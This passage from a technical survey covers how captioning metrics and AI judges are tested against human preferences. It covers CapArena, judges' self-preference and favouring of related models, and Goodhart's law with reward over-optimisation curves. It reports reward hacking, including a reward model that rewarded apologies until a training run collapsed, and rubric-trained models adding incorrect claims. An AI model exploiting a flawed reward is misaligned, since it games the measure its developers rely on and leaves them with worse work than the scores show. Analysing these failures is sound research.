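More captions make A more accurate and B more consistently wrong. Bias can change the ranking only if it differs between the models, so a metric that overrated both by 0.04 would still rank them correctly.

A test on single captions would still favour B. If the human scores of each model's captions have a standard deviation of 0.20, the Pearson correlation with those scores over all 6,000 captions is 0.56 for A and 0.89 for B.

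Real metrics have such biases because each model's captions have typical features, such as a certain length, that a metric may reward or penalise. In *VCRScore*, Ruiz, Ramírez and Moctezuma (2024) had four people rate short captions of 100 photographs. The captions came from six sources, five models and a set of human writers. The raters put one older model, the Meshed-Memory Transformer, fourth of the six, while METEOR put it first and CLIPScore put it last. Ruiz and colleagues mention that its captions tend to end abruptly, which may explain part of the difference. A calculation error is also possible, because its METEOR score (0.521) is far above the next highest (0.325).

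### CapArena

Properly testing whether a metric can rank models requires many models and many human votes. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected 6,522 human judgments, each comparing two detailed captions, from a pool written by 14 vision-language models and by people. Five of the models were commercial, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and nine were open, ranging from the small LLaVA-1.5 to the 90-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The photographs and human captions came from DOCCI, a collection of everyday scenes with long, careful descriptions.

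Cheng and colleagues first had annotators score each caption from 1 to 5. They abandoned this because nearly all the captions got the main content right and the scores were inconsistent. Instead, they showed annotators two anonymous captions and asked which was better, allowing ties. The guidelines covered precision and informativeness, with a heavy penalty for invented objects and a lighter one for padding. For a photograph of a mural, for example, annotators preferred a caption that described a deity or spiritual figure to one that described a woman with long dark hair.

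The annotators were graduate students in natural language processing, including the paper's first four authors. They spent an average of 142 seconds on each judgment and about 257 hours in total. When different annotators judged the same 400 pairs, they agreed 78.2 percent of the time. Cheng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to differing views of which parts of a picture matter.

Fifteen competitors form 105 possible pairings, so each pairing received about 62 votes on average, with more going to models of similar strength. A Bradley–Terry model turned these votes into a ranking. It gives each competitor i a strength s_i and assumes that

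P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_i − s_j))

Equal strengths give each side an even chance of winning, and a lead of 1 gives the stronger side a 73 percent chance. The fitting procedure finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. A win over a strong model therefore counts for more than a win over a weak one, and the method can rank two models that were seldom compared directly. GPT-4o ranked level with the human captions or slightly above them. Most open models ranked below the commercial ones, with InternVL2-26B as the exception.

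Cheng and colleagues then replaced the human votes with verdicts from metrics. In each pair, the caption with the higher score won. Differences below a threshold counted as ties, which made ties about as common as in the human votes. Vision-language judges instead saw the image and both captions and picked a winner. Caption-level agreement is the share of pairs on which the metric's verdict matched the human's. For model-level agreement, the researchers ranked the models using the metric's verdicts and compared the result with the human ranking.

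The table gives the main results. The rank correlation is Spearman's, which is the Pearson correlation between positions in the two rankings. The last column, calculated from the published Kendall's tau, shows how many of the 91 pairs of models the metric ranked in the wrong order.

| Metric | Caption-level agreement | Rank correlation | Model pairs in wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.325 | −0.574 | 66 |
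| CIDEr | 0.384 | −0.279 | 55 |
| SPICE | 0.417 | 0.275 | 35 |
| FLEUR | 0.458 | 0.393 | 32 |
| BLEU | 0.474 | 0.424 | 31 |
| Polos | 0.479 | 0.420 | 29 |
| VDC-Score | 0.557 | 0.890 | 12 |
| METEOR | 0.576 | 0.785 | 19 |
| Caption length | 0.585 | 0.710 | 19 |
| LLaVA-OneVision as judge | 0.606 | 0.921 | 10 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.628 | 0.930 | 9 |
| GPT-4o as judge, with references | 0.627 | 0.943 | 7 |

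METEOR matches human preferences on more caption pairs than VDC-Score does (0.576 against 0.557), but its model rankings correlate less well with human rankings (0.785 against 0.890). VDC-Score, originally a video metric, splits the reference caption into questions and answers and has a language model check them against the new caption. Choosing the longer caption beats both metrics on single pairs but has a lower rank correlation than either. Length is a fair guide to which caption people prefer, but scoring by length consistently favors wordy models.

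CLIPScore's correlation of −0.574 means that it ranks the models largely in reverse order. It was designed for short captions, and on these long ones it agreed with people least, at 0.266, on the most unequal pairs of models, which should be the easiest to judge. FLEUR uses a vision-language model but still ranks the models about as badly as BLEU. It scores one caption at a time and was built for short ones, while the judges at the bottom of the table compare two captions side by side.

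These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 14 models. By the usual approximation, the 95 percent intervals are roughly 0.44 to 0.93 for METEOR and 0.68 to 0.97 for VDC-Score. The intervals overlap, so the evidence that VDC-Score ranks models better in general is weaker than the evidence that good agreement on captions doesn't guarantee a good ranking.

Cheng and colleagues also measured each metric's bias toward each model by subtracting the model's average win rate under human votes from its win rate under the metric. A positive difference means that the metric overrates the model. The differences average 4.4 percentage points for GPT-4o and 8.2 for METEOR, and different metrics favour different models. They conclude that GPT-4o's disagreements with people are mostly random, which would explain why they largely cancel out in the ranking.

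However, the average difference reflects random errors as well as bias. If a judge reverses a fifth of its verdicts at random, a model that should win 80 percent of its comparisons wins only 68 percent, and one that should win 20 percent wins 32. The map would then show every strong model as underrated and every weak one as overrated, even though their order hadn't changed. Some of GPT-4o's 4.4 points probably come from random errors like these, which don't affect the ranking. GPT-4o puts 9 model pairs in the wrong order and METEOR puts 19, which is better evidence that GPT-4o is less biased.

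### Close pairs and newer models

The ranking is easier to get right because the 14 models differ so much in quality. Cheng and colleagues divided the pairs of models into four levels by how far apart they were in the human ranking. The table shows agreement with the human votes for the closest and the most widely separated levels. The first row shows how often two people agreed with each other, based on a check of 100 pairs per level.

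| | Most unequal models | Most similar models |
|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 0.810 | 0.620 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.740 | 0.557 |
| METEOR | 0.657 | 0.530 |
| VDC-Score | 0.687 | 0.460 |

When the models being compared are similar, GPT-4o as a judge leads METEOR by less than three points. METEOR beats VDC-Score overall because it does better on similar models, while VDC-Score does better on unequal ones. A developer is more likely to compare a new model with its previous version or a close competitor than to compare GPT-4o with LLaVA-1.5. The correlation of 0.943 is weak evidence of how often a judge gets such close comparisons right.

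Cheng and colleagues turned their best judge into an automatic benchmark, CapArena-Auto. A new model captions 600 DOCCI images. GPT-4o then compares these captions with those from three baselines (GPT-4o itself, CogVLM-19B and MiniCPM-8B), using the human caption as a reference. The model gains a point for each win and loses one for each loss. The baselines differ in quality so that the score doesn't depend on the quirks of a single opponent. One run costs about $4. The benchmark's ranking of the original 14 models correlated with the human ranking at 0.943, compared with 0.859 for METEOR on the DOCCI images.

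Researchers now use the benchmark to score models that were not part of the human voting in 2024 and early 2025, sometimes with a different judge. *CCCaption* (2026) reports that a model with two billion parameters scores well above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the commercial models in the original study. *ReflectCAP* (2026), which gives a captioning model written notes on its typical mistakes, uses GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. With these notes, GPT-4.1-mini scores 90.0, ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 at 70.0. The notes may well improve the captions, but GPT-4.1-mini is judging captions it wrote itself. In *RubiCap*, Huang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) use GPT-4.1 as the judge, citing CapArena's close alignment with human judgments. That alignment was measured with other judges on older models and may not carry over.

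### Judges that favour their own captions

GPT-4o was both a judge and a competitor in CapArena. A judge that scores its own captions too highly shows self-preference, and this bias doesn't average out because it recurs in every caption. Self-preference is hard to measure because the judge's captions may deserve their high scores.

Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, tried to separate the two explanations. They had 12 vision-language models each write a one-sentence caption for 4,500 images, then had all 12 score all the captions, with and without references, which produced almost 1.3 million scores. Their method works as follows:

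1. Put the average scores in a table with a row for each captioning model and a column for each judge.
2. Standardise each column, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This removes differences between strict and lenient judges.
3. Standardise each row in the same way, which removes differences between good and bad captioning models.
4. Read the diagonal, where each judge scores its own captions. A positive number means that the judge rates them higher than the other judges do, after both adjustments.

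All 12 numbers were positive, both with and without references. With references, they ranged from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.55 for GPT-4o to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.02 for InternVL2.5. Qwen's low figure is partly an artefact, since one other judge gave its captions an extremely low score, and without that judge it rises to 0.93. In one caption, Gemini mistook wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who was not in the picture. Most judges scored the caption lower than they usually scored captions by Gemini or other models, but Gemini gave it a perfect 1.000, compared with its average of 0.761.

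Some judges also favoured related models. Among the four models built on Qwen language models, 9 of the 12 scores for one another's captions were above zero. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two later LLaVA models that reuse parts of its training data or network. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other, for unknown reasons.

These numbers show that self-preference is common, but not how much it changes a ranking. They are in standard deviations across judges, and with 12 judges the highest possible value is about 3.3. InternVL's 3.02 therefore means that almost no other judge rated its captions as highly as it did. If the other 11 judges agreed closely, even a small gap in rating points could produce that value. The method also compares each judge only with the other judges, because it has no human ratings of these captions. It could therefore mistake a judge for biased when that judge gave credit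 for a correct detail the others missed, and it can't detect a bias that all 12 share.

The result is mildly reassuring for CapArena, since GPT-4o was among the least self-favouring judges. Its self-favouring score did rise from 0.55 to 1.08 without references, so giving it the human caption may have helped in more than one way. But the experiment used ratings of single sentences, whereas CapArena compared whole paragraphs.

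Models with different names may still be related, because developers often train small captioning models on captions written by larger ones. Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Preference Leakage* that language-model judges favour student models trained on text from a model related to the judge, and that this bias is harder to detect than previously reported biases. A small open captioning model trained on GPT-4o's captions could therefore gain an advantage when GPT-4o is the judge.

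A judge can also favour a style. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that giving judges the image barely improved their accuracy. They were more accurate when people preferred the more informative answer than when people preferred a less informative but more correct one. This effect was stronger than the bias towards length. In captioning, this bias would help a model that adds plausible details whether or not they are in the picture.

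One remedy is to combine judges. Koyama and colleagues took a weighted average of five, including GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, and fitted the weights to human ratings from the Nebula training set. Without references and on the same scale, this panel's scores for the 12 models' captions ranged from −0.90 to 0.67, whereas the judges' scores for their own captions ranged from 0.86 to 3.03. The panel's lowest score was for LLaVA-OneVision, one of its own members, which it now seems to underrate. The panel agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o alone did on Nebula (tau 56.4 against 56.1) and somewhat less well on Flickr8k-Expert (59.0 against 61.5).

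### Does the ranking survive a change of judge?

If self-preference often changed rankings, replacing the judge should change them too, but doing so had little effect in several recent captioning benchmarks. *AVCap* (2026), a study of captions for video with sound, scored ten systems with both Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 gave higher scores throughout but ranked all ten in the same order. The Gemini judge did not favour Gemini models either. Gemini 2.5 Pro led the study's own smaller model by 3.5 points under Gemini and 3.8 under GPT.

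*CapProbe* (2026) used three judges, two Qwen models and one Llama model, to compare its three best captioning models. All three judges ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro first, ahead of two Qwen models. Each judge reads only the caption and uses it to answer multiple-choice questions about the picture. This depends less on taste than choosing the better caption does, which probably explains part of the agreement. The absolute scores still varied a good deal, because some judges guessed when the caption lacked the answer and others did not.

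*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) had a much less favourable result for chat models, for which human votes are plentiful. The study used 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous replies. Five judges from three companies judged each comparison twice, once with the replies in each order. The median Kendall's tau between the judges' rankings of nine systems and the human ranking was 0.67, although the researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that it would exceed 0.8.

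| Judge | Tau with human ranking | System pairs in wrong order (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 0.78 | 4 |

The two cheap judges at the top agreed with voters more closely than the larger Claude models did. Their verdicts weren't necessarily more correct, since voters may prefer a pleasant reply to an accurate one. GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor result.

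Han and Kim also tested how many verdicts each judge needed to find the winner in 23 pairs of systems where humans clearly preferred one. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts per pair to reproduce the human result reliably in 22 of the pairs. Opus failed in 8 pairs and Luna in 16, even with up to 100 verdicts. In many of these pairs, the judge's win rate favored the system that humans liked less, as metric B's scores did in the worked example, so more verdicts would not help.

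Three of the five judges, Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite, favoured systems from their own provider more than voters did. For example, voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges ranked it fourth. But Haiku, also from Anthropic, underrated Anthropic's systems, and Luna, from OpenAI, favoured them. A developer therefore can't rely on choosing a judge from a company with no model in the comparison to remove the bias. A simple majority vote of the five judges did worse than the best single judge, but it counted the judges equally, whereas the captioning panel used weights fitted to human ratings.

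Agreement between two judges is also weak evidence. Haiku and Flash-Lite each reached the same conclusion as humans in 22 of the 23 pairs, and both got the same pair wrong. Requiring a second judge to agree filtered out most of Luna's errors, but left a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs.

*The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) measured how much verdicts vary within and between language-model judges. With typical randomness in its output, a judge agreed with its earlier verdict 86 percent of the time, while two different judges agreed 76 percent of the time. Repeating a judgment can average out the variation within a judge, but not its consistent preferences.

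The captioning studies are more relevant to this section's question than the chat study, but they compare judges with one another, not with people, so they could miss a bias that the judges share. Only the chat study could check each judge's ranking against human votes on the same items, and there the choice of judge mattered a great deal.

### Evidence for DCScore and SodaM

Two other metrics for detailed captions have been tested against human judgments of whole models. *Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduced DCScore, which splits a caption into small statements, much as SPICE does. A language model checks which statements also appear in a detailed human caption, and GPT-4o checks each one against the image. Precision is the share of statements that are true. Recall is the share of the human caption's content that the model's caption covers, with credit for true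 details that the human caption lacks. The final score averages two F-scores, one for all statements and one for purely descriptive statements.

On 500 captions rated by people, DCScore had a Pearson correlation of 0.66 with the ratings, compared with 0.42 for FLEUR, the next best metric. The paper doesn't give the number of raters and still has the placeholder "X" in its place. To test model ranking, Ye and colleagues used votes from a public website where people compare vision-language models. The human ranking of 13 models on image description had a rank correlation of 0.90 with DCScore's ranking on 400 other images.

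*TimeChat-Captioner* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced SodaM, a metric for captions of videos with sound. SodaM first matches the scenes in a model's caption with those in a human description by their start and end times. A language model then checks which items from the human description the caption covers. Three experts made 129 blind comparisons between five systems. With ties excluded, SodaM agreed with 77.9 percent of their choices, METEOR with 55.7 percent and CIDEr with 47.5 percent.

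The table compares the model-level evidence for both metrics with that for CapArena's best judge. The intervals are approximate and treat the systems as a random sample.

| | GPT-4o with references | DCScore | SodaM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems ranked | 14 | 13 | 5 |
| Human comparisons | 6,522 | over 1,000 | 129 |
| Comparisons per pair | about 62 | about 13 | about 13 |
| Correlation with human ranking or ratings | 0.943 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
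| 95 percent interval | 0.83 to 0.98 | 0.69 to 0.97 | 0.51 to 1.00 |

SodaM's correlation is the highest but has the weakest evidence behind it. It is also a Pearson correlation of scores, while the other two are rank correlations. If people prefer the better of two systems in 60 percent of comparisons, a majority of 13 votes picks that system only 77 percent of the time, compared with about 94 percent for 62 votes. Fitting all the pairs together reduces this uncertainty, but a human ranking based on only 13 votes per pair can easily have two similar systems in the wrong order.

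Yao and colleagues had also developed two of the five systems themselves, and had trained one of them with SodaM as part of its reward. DCScore has been the basis for a training signal too.

Yao and colleagues recomputed SodaM with four different judges and report that the rankings agreed closely. Their own trained model came first every time, but two judges ranked some of the lower models differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku ranked the other in-house model above Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other three judges ranked it slightly below. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked Qwen2.5-Omni above Qwen3-Omni, although the experts preferred Qwen3-Omni in 75 percent of comparisons. Even with that pair in the wrong order, SodaM's correlation with the human ratings was 0.93.

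## Why optimising a good metric can lower quality

A developer can use a metric to improve captions as well as to rank models. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n captions for a picture and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the metric's score for each caption is the reward, and each update changes the model to make high-scoring captions more likely. According to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," so the metric may become a less reliable measure of quality when used in these ways.

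The argument that this can happen even to a metric that agrees well with people has four steps:

1. People validated the metric on ordinary captions, which came from human writers and existing models.
2. Optimisation favours captions with unusually high scores.
3. Among those captions, unusually many are ones that the metric overrates.
4. The agreement found in validation therefore doesn't carry over to the captions that optimisation produces.

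Developers usually validate metrics on ordinary captions, but they could instead ask people to rate the model's latest captions throughout training and refit the metric to those ratings. This costs money, so most rely on fixed collections of ratings. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on such collections may be misleading if the model in training writes captions quite different from those in the collection.

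Developers can also keep captions close to ordinary ones by penalising the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's and is zero when the two are identical. But KL is an average over everything a model writes, and a small change in the wrong direction can still do damage. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's reward rose between training steps 15 and 45 while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 percent, even though the KL divergence stayed very small, below 0.01.

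The top-scoring captions can also include many overrated ones and still be the best available. Whether they are the best depends on how accurate the metric is among the captions it scores highest, because optimisation hardly uses the rest. Best-of-20 selection takes a caption from the metric's top tenth 88 percent of the time, and from its bottom half about once in a million. Published correlations are little guide to accuracy within that top tenth, because they mostly reflect how well a metric detects captions that don't belong to the picture, and a decent captioning model rarely writes those.

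Finally, a metric that does better in validation can still be a worse reward. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used small language-model judges to train other models to write stories, with a large fixed judge standing in for readers. Fitting the small judges to the large judge's verdicts raised both their accuracy and the peak quality of the stories, so accuracy matters. But judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate on human-written stories than judges that answered directly, and in seven of eight matched settings the models they trained wrote worse stories. In another test, a judge with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better writing model than a later version of the same judge with 82.3 percent accuracy.

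This is direct evidence that validation can fail to carry over, but the large judge also answered directly, so it may share preferences with the small direct-answer judges. A different model compared the stories in two of the settings and preferred those from the direct-answer judges in only 42 of 80 cases.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways optimisation can break the link between a metric and the goal behind it.

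*Regressional* Goodhart comes from random error and affects every inexact metric. Of twenty captions for the dog on the beach, the one with the highest score is probably good, but chance has probably raised its score too, perhaps because its wording happens to match a reference.

In *extremal* Goodhart, the relationship between the metric and the goal changes at extreme scores, outside the range where people checked it. Among captions of five to fifteen words, longer ones usually contain more information, so a learned metric may come to reward length. Optimising for that metric could then produce eighty-word captions that are mostly repetition or guesswork. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the problem to extending a curve beyond the data, and notes that it doesn't arise with typical outputs.

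*Causal* Goodhart arises when someone changes a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. People who look closely at a picture tend to describe it in specific words and accurately. A model that learns to write "border collie" for every brown dog uses specific words without identifying the breed.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with its own aims. For example, if a company knows that a public leaderboard's judge gives higher scores to captions with confident detail, it can tune its captions to match and rank higher without describing pictures any better.

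Selecting from finished captions can produce regressional and extremal effects. Training can also produce causal effects, because it changes how the model writes. The four effects often occur together, and a single bad caption is rarely enough to tell which one produced it.

### Normal errors

Regressional Goodhart on its own is fairly harmless. Suppose that scores and quality both follow normal distributions and have a correlation of 0.7. If both are in standard deviations from their averages, then

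expected quality = 0.7 × score

and a caption 3 standard deviations up on the metric has an expected quality of 2.1.

If a caption's score is its quality plus an independent error, a correlation of 0.7 between score and quality means that quality accounts for 0.7² = 49 percent of the variance in scores, and error for 51 percent. If quality has a standard deviation of 1 point, scores have a standard deviation of 1/0.7 = 1.43 points, so a score 3 standard deviations above the mean is 4.29 points above it. On average, those points divide in the same proportions as the variance, with 2.10 coming from quality and 2.19 from error.

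The metric therefore overstates the caption's quality, but the caption is still very good. Only about 1 in 600 captions with that score would be worse than average. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves that with independent normal errors, expected quality always rises with the score. Under these conditions, optimising the metric can improve quality less than the score suggests, but it can't lower expected quality.

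Among the selected captions, the top 2.3 percent by score, the correlation falls to 0.31 because their scores differ so little, but their average quality is still 1.66 standard deviations above the mean. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) call this pattern benign and show that it also occurs when quality and error are correlated, provided that both are normally distributed and quality varies more than error. A lower correlation among the top-scoring captions therefore does not prove that optimisation has lowered quality.

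### Rare, large errors

The reassuring result depends on extreme errors being very rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

A caption can score 10 points above average on a metric because of its quality, the metric's error, or both. If quality and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the most likely explanation is 5 points of quality and 5 of error, which is about 72 billion times as likely as average quality with an error of 10. If the error instead has a heavy tail, with a probability density that falls as the fourth power of its size, average quality with an error of 10 is about 17,000 times as likely as the even split. In that case, the caption is almost certainly ordinary, and its high score comes mostly from error.

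Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) formalised this reasoning in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They proved that if the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of outputs above a score threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises, so the gain from optimisation disappears. A commenter on the forum post *when is goodhart catastrophic* objected that "catastrophic" is too strong for a result no worse than not optimising. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied a similar setting and found that when errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality, higher scores correlate with lower quality among the top outputs.

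Limiting the KL divergence from the starting model doesn't solve the problem. A model can raise its average reward by about c if it produces outputs with a huge reward t in a fraction c/t of cases. Kwa and colleagues show that when rewards have a heavy tail, the KL divergence needed for this shrinks to zero as t grows. A model could therefore have an enormous average reward while being almost identical to the starting model and no better.

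Many caption metrics have a maximum score, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. Rare, large errors can still have the same effect. Suppose a metric measures quality perfectly, except that 1 caption in 1,000 contains some quirk, such as a repeated phrase, that makes the metric return 10 regardless of quality. Over all captions, its correlation with quality is 0.95, higher than that of any real caption metric. The table shows the results of using this metric for best-of-n selection.

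| Captions per picture | Chance that at least one has the quirk | Expected quality of the chosen caption | Expected quality with a perfect metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.52 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.19 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 3.85 |

A validation set of a few thousand captions would contain only a handful with the quirk, so they would hardly affect the correlation. A model trained on the metric is much more likely to come across it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model for chat that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies. The language model trained with it apologised more and more until the training run collapsed.

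### The over-optimisation curves

Researchers had often seen quality fall during optimisation, but collecting enough human ratings to measure it carefully was too expensive. Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used a large reward model, a network that scores a chatbot's answers, in place of human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels, then optimised language models to score well on the proxies and tracked the gold score. In their experiments, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

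Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and R the gain in gold score. The curves that fitted best were

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the proxy, and the two methods have separate coefficients. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

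Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. Then R = d − 0.2d², and its slope, 1 − 0.4d, reaches zero at d = 2.5. The peak gain is 2.5 − 0.2 × 6.25 = 1.25. At that point the KL divergence, d², is 6.25, which corresponds to about 1,400 captions per picture.

| Captions per picture (n) | Distance d | Gain in true quality R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
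| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

With these coefficients, choosing the best of ten captions gives 72 percent of the possible gain, and losing all of that gain would take an impractically large number of captions. Gao and colleagues proposed the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed its prediction for n = 60,000.

The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model than best-of-n can, because each update begins where the last one ended. It also needs more KL divergence for the same gain or loss, so KL divergence can't be used to compare how strongly the two methods optimise. Larger proxies had a smaller β, and proxies trained on more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty worked much like stopping early, and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance.

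In these experiments, the gold model defined quality, so the results can't show what happens when human raters themselves reward the wrong things. The experiments also used chatbot answers rather than captions. The next two sections cover experiments with captioning models.

If a metric's errors were normal and independent of quality, optimising the metric would keep raising quality, so such errors can't explain why quality falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Heavy-tailed errors could also explain it, but Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models looked mostly light-tailed, and a search for text with extreme scores found none large enough to cause a problem. They suspect that error and quality are not independent, because the features that a proxy overrates may be ones that people dislike.

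If a metric's errors depend on output quality, optimisation can stop improving quality even when the errors are light-tailed. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the metric scores very good and very bad outputs exactly, but makes normally distributed errors with mean zero on outputs within 1 standard deviation of average quality. The highest scores then go to middling outputs with large positive errors. As selection gets stronger, quality levels off at 1 standard deviation above average (the paper gives the limit as 0, which appears to be a slip). Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a worse case, in which errors are heavy-tailed and tend to be largest for the worst outputs, so optimisation drives quality towards its minimum.

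### What later work confirmed and revised

The rise and fall also appears in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's reinforcement learning formula to methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same shape for rewards based on written grading criteria, when the models were tested on tasks unlike those they were trained on. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found it in best-of-n selection, and got steady improvement instead by subtracting a penalty for unusual outputs.

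Quality doesn't always fall, however. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly general conditions, true quality in best-of-n selection has at most one turning point as n grows. It may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. If it has risen and begun to fall, a larger n will not make it rise again.

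Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of rating data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied one. With M comparisons and a KL limit of K, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

Beyond a KL divergence of about ln M, optimisation is no longer backed by information about what people prefer, so the sensible amount of optimisation depends on how many ratings the metric learned from. More ratings help slowly. In the simplest form of the rule, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 40 percent. The rule fitted experiments over that range well, but the experiments again used a gold model in place of people, and they tested selection and reweighting of existing answers, not reinforcement learning.

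Other recent work shows that a single quality curve can miss specific declines in quality. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot controllers with a reward computed from images and found that overall success could rise while one kind of failure became more common. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar pattern in written answers. About 90 percent of the reward came from criteria that require an answer to contain something. Training raised the share of these criteria that answers met from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, but the share met for criteria about avoiding something fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. The answers also became longer and made more incorrect claims, although the results don't prove that the criteria caused this. A caption metric that mainly checks how much of a reference a caption covers has the same imbalance, and could reward a model for adding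 objects that may not be in the image.

### Choosing a finished model and training a new one

Choosing among finished models optimises a metric only weakly. Suppose a developer has ten models whose average scores correlate at 0.9 with their true quality, and both are normally distributed. The model with the highest score will on average be 0.9 × 1.54 = 1.39 standard deviations better than the typical one, compared with 1.54 for a perfect choice. Even with a bad metric, the worst the developer can do is pick the weakest of the ten.

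Choosing between models with a metric can do no worse than pick the worst candidate, but training on the metric can produce captions worse than those of any model the developer started with. Training can involve thousands of updates, each of which favours whatever the metric overrates in the captions the model is now writing. The same metric can therefore be good enough for choosing a model and too weak for training one. Selection becomes riskier when a developer uses one metric to pick from thousands of saved versions and settings, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a model that the metric greatly overrates.

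Optimisation is harmless if the metric's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, or if it stops before true quality peaks. Khalaf and colleagues give a method for finding this peak in best-of-n selection, but it needs a sample of outputs with both true quality scores and metric scores.

Optimisation is also safe if the metric ranks the best captions correctly. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated the effect of a reward model that ranks only the top 10 percent of outputs correctly and misorders the rest. At moderate KL divergence, the result was almost as good as with a perfect reward. The calculation assumes that no misordered output scores in the top 10 percent, whereas the quirk in the earlier example let such outputs score that high. When the reward model instead reversed the order of the best outputs, quality looked acceptable at first and then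 collapsed. Current caption metrics are weakest at ranking the best captions, as their low tau showed when the lowest-rated captions were excluded.

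## Models trained on word-overlap and image-text similarity scores

Captioning researchers began training models on metric scores in 2015. They started with BLEU, soon preferred CIDEr and later tried CLIPScore. Training nearly always raised the scores, but it sometimes introduced obvious flaws into the captions.

### Self-critical sequence training

A captioning model writes one word at a time, giving every word in its vocabulary a probability at each step. In ordinary training, the model receives a picture and the first few words of a human caption, and learns to give the caption's next word a higher probability. It is never trained to continue from its own words, so one odd word can make the rest of a caption worse. Ordinary training also doesn't directly optimize the scores developers later use to compare whole captions.

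Metric scores are awkward to train on, because a tiny change in the model's probabilities usually leaves the caption, and so its score, exactly the same. Reinforcement learning gets around this by trying out different captions. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, introduced a simple version that many later studies adopted. It starts from a model that has had ordinary training and repeats four steps for each picture:

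1. The model writes a "greedy" caption by taking the most probable word at every step, as it will when people use it.
2. The model writes a second caption by drawing each word at random according to its probabilities.
3. The metric scores both captions, and the training program subtracts the greedy caption's score from the sampled caption's.
4. If the difference is positive, the program makes every word of the sampled caption more probable. If it is negative, the program makes them less probable.

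The size of the update depends on the difference. Each word's probability comes from a raw number that the model computes for it, and the update raises that number in proportion to

(sampled reward − greedy reward) × (1 − p)

where p is the word's current probability. Subtracting the greedy reward makes training more stable, and it means that a caption gains only if it beats what the model would normally write.

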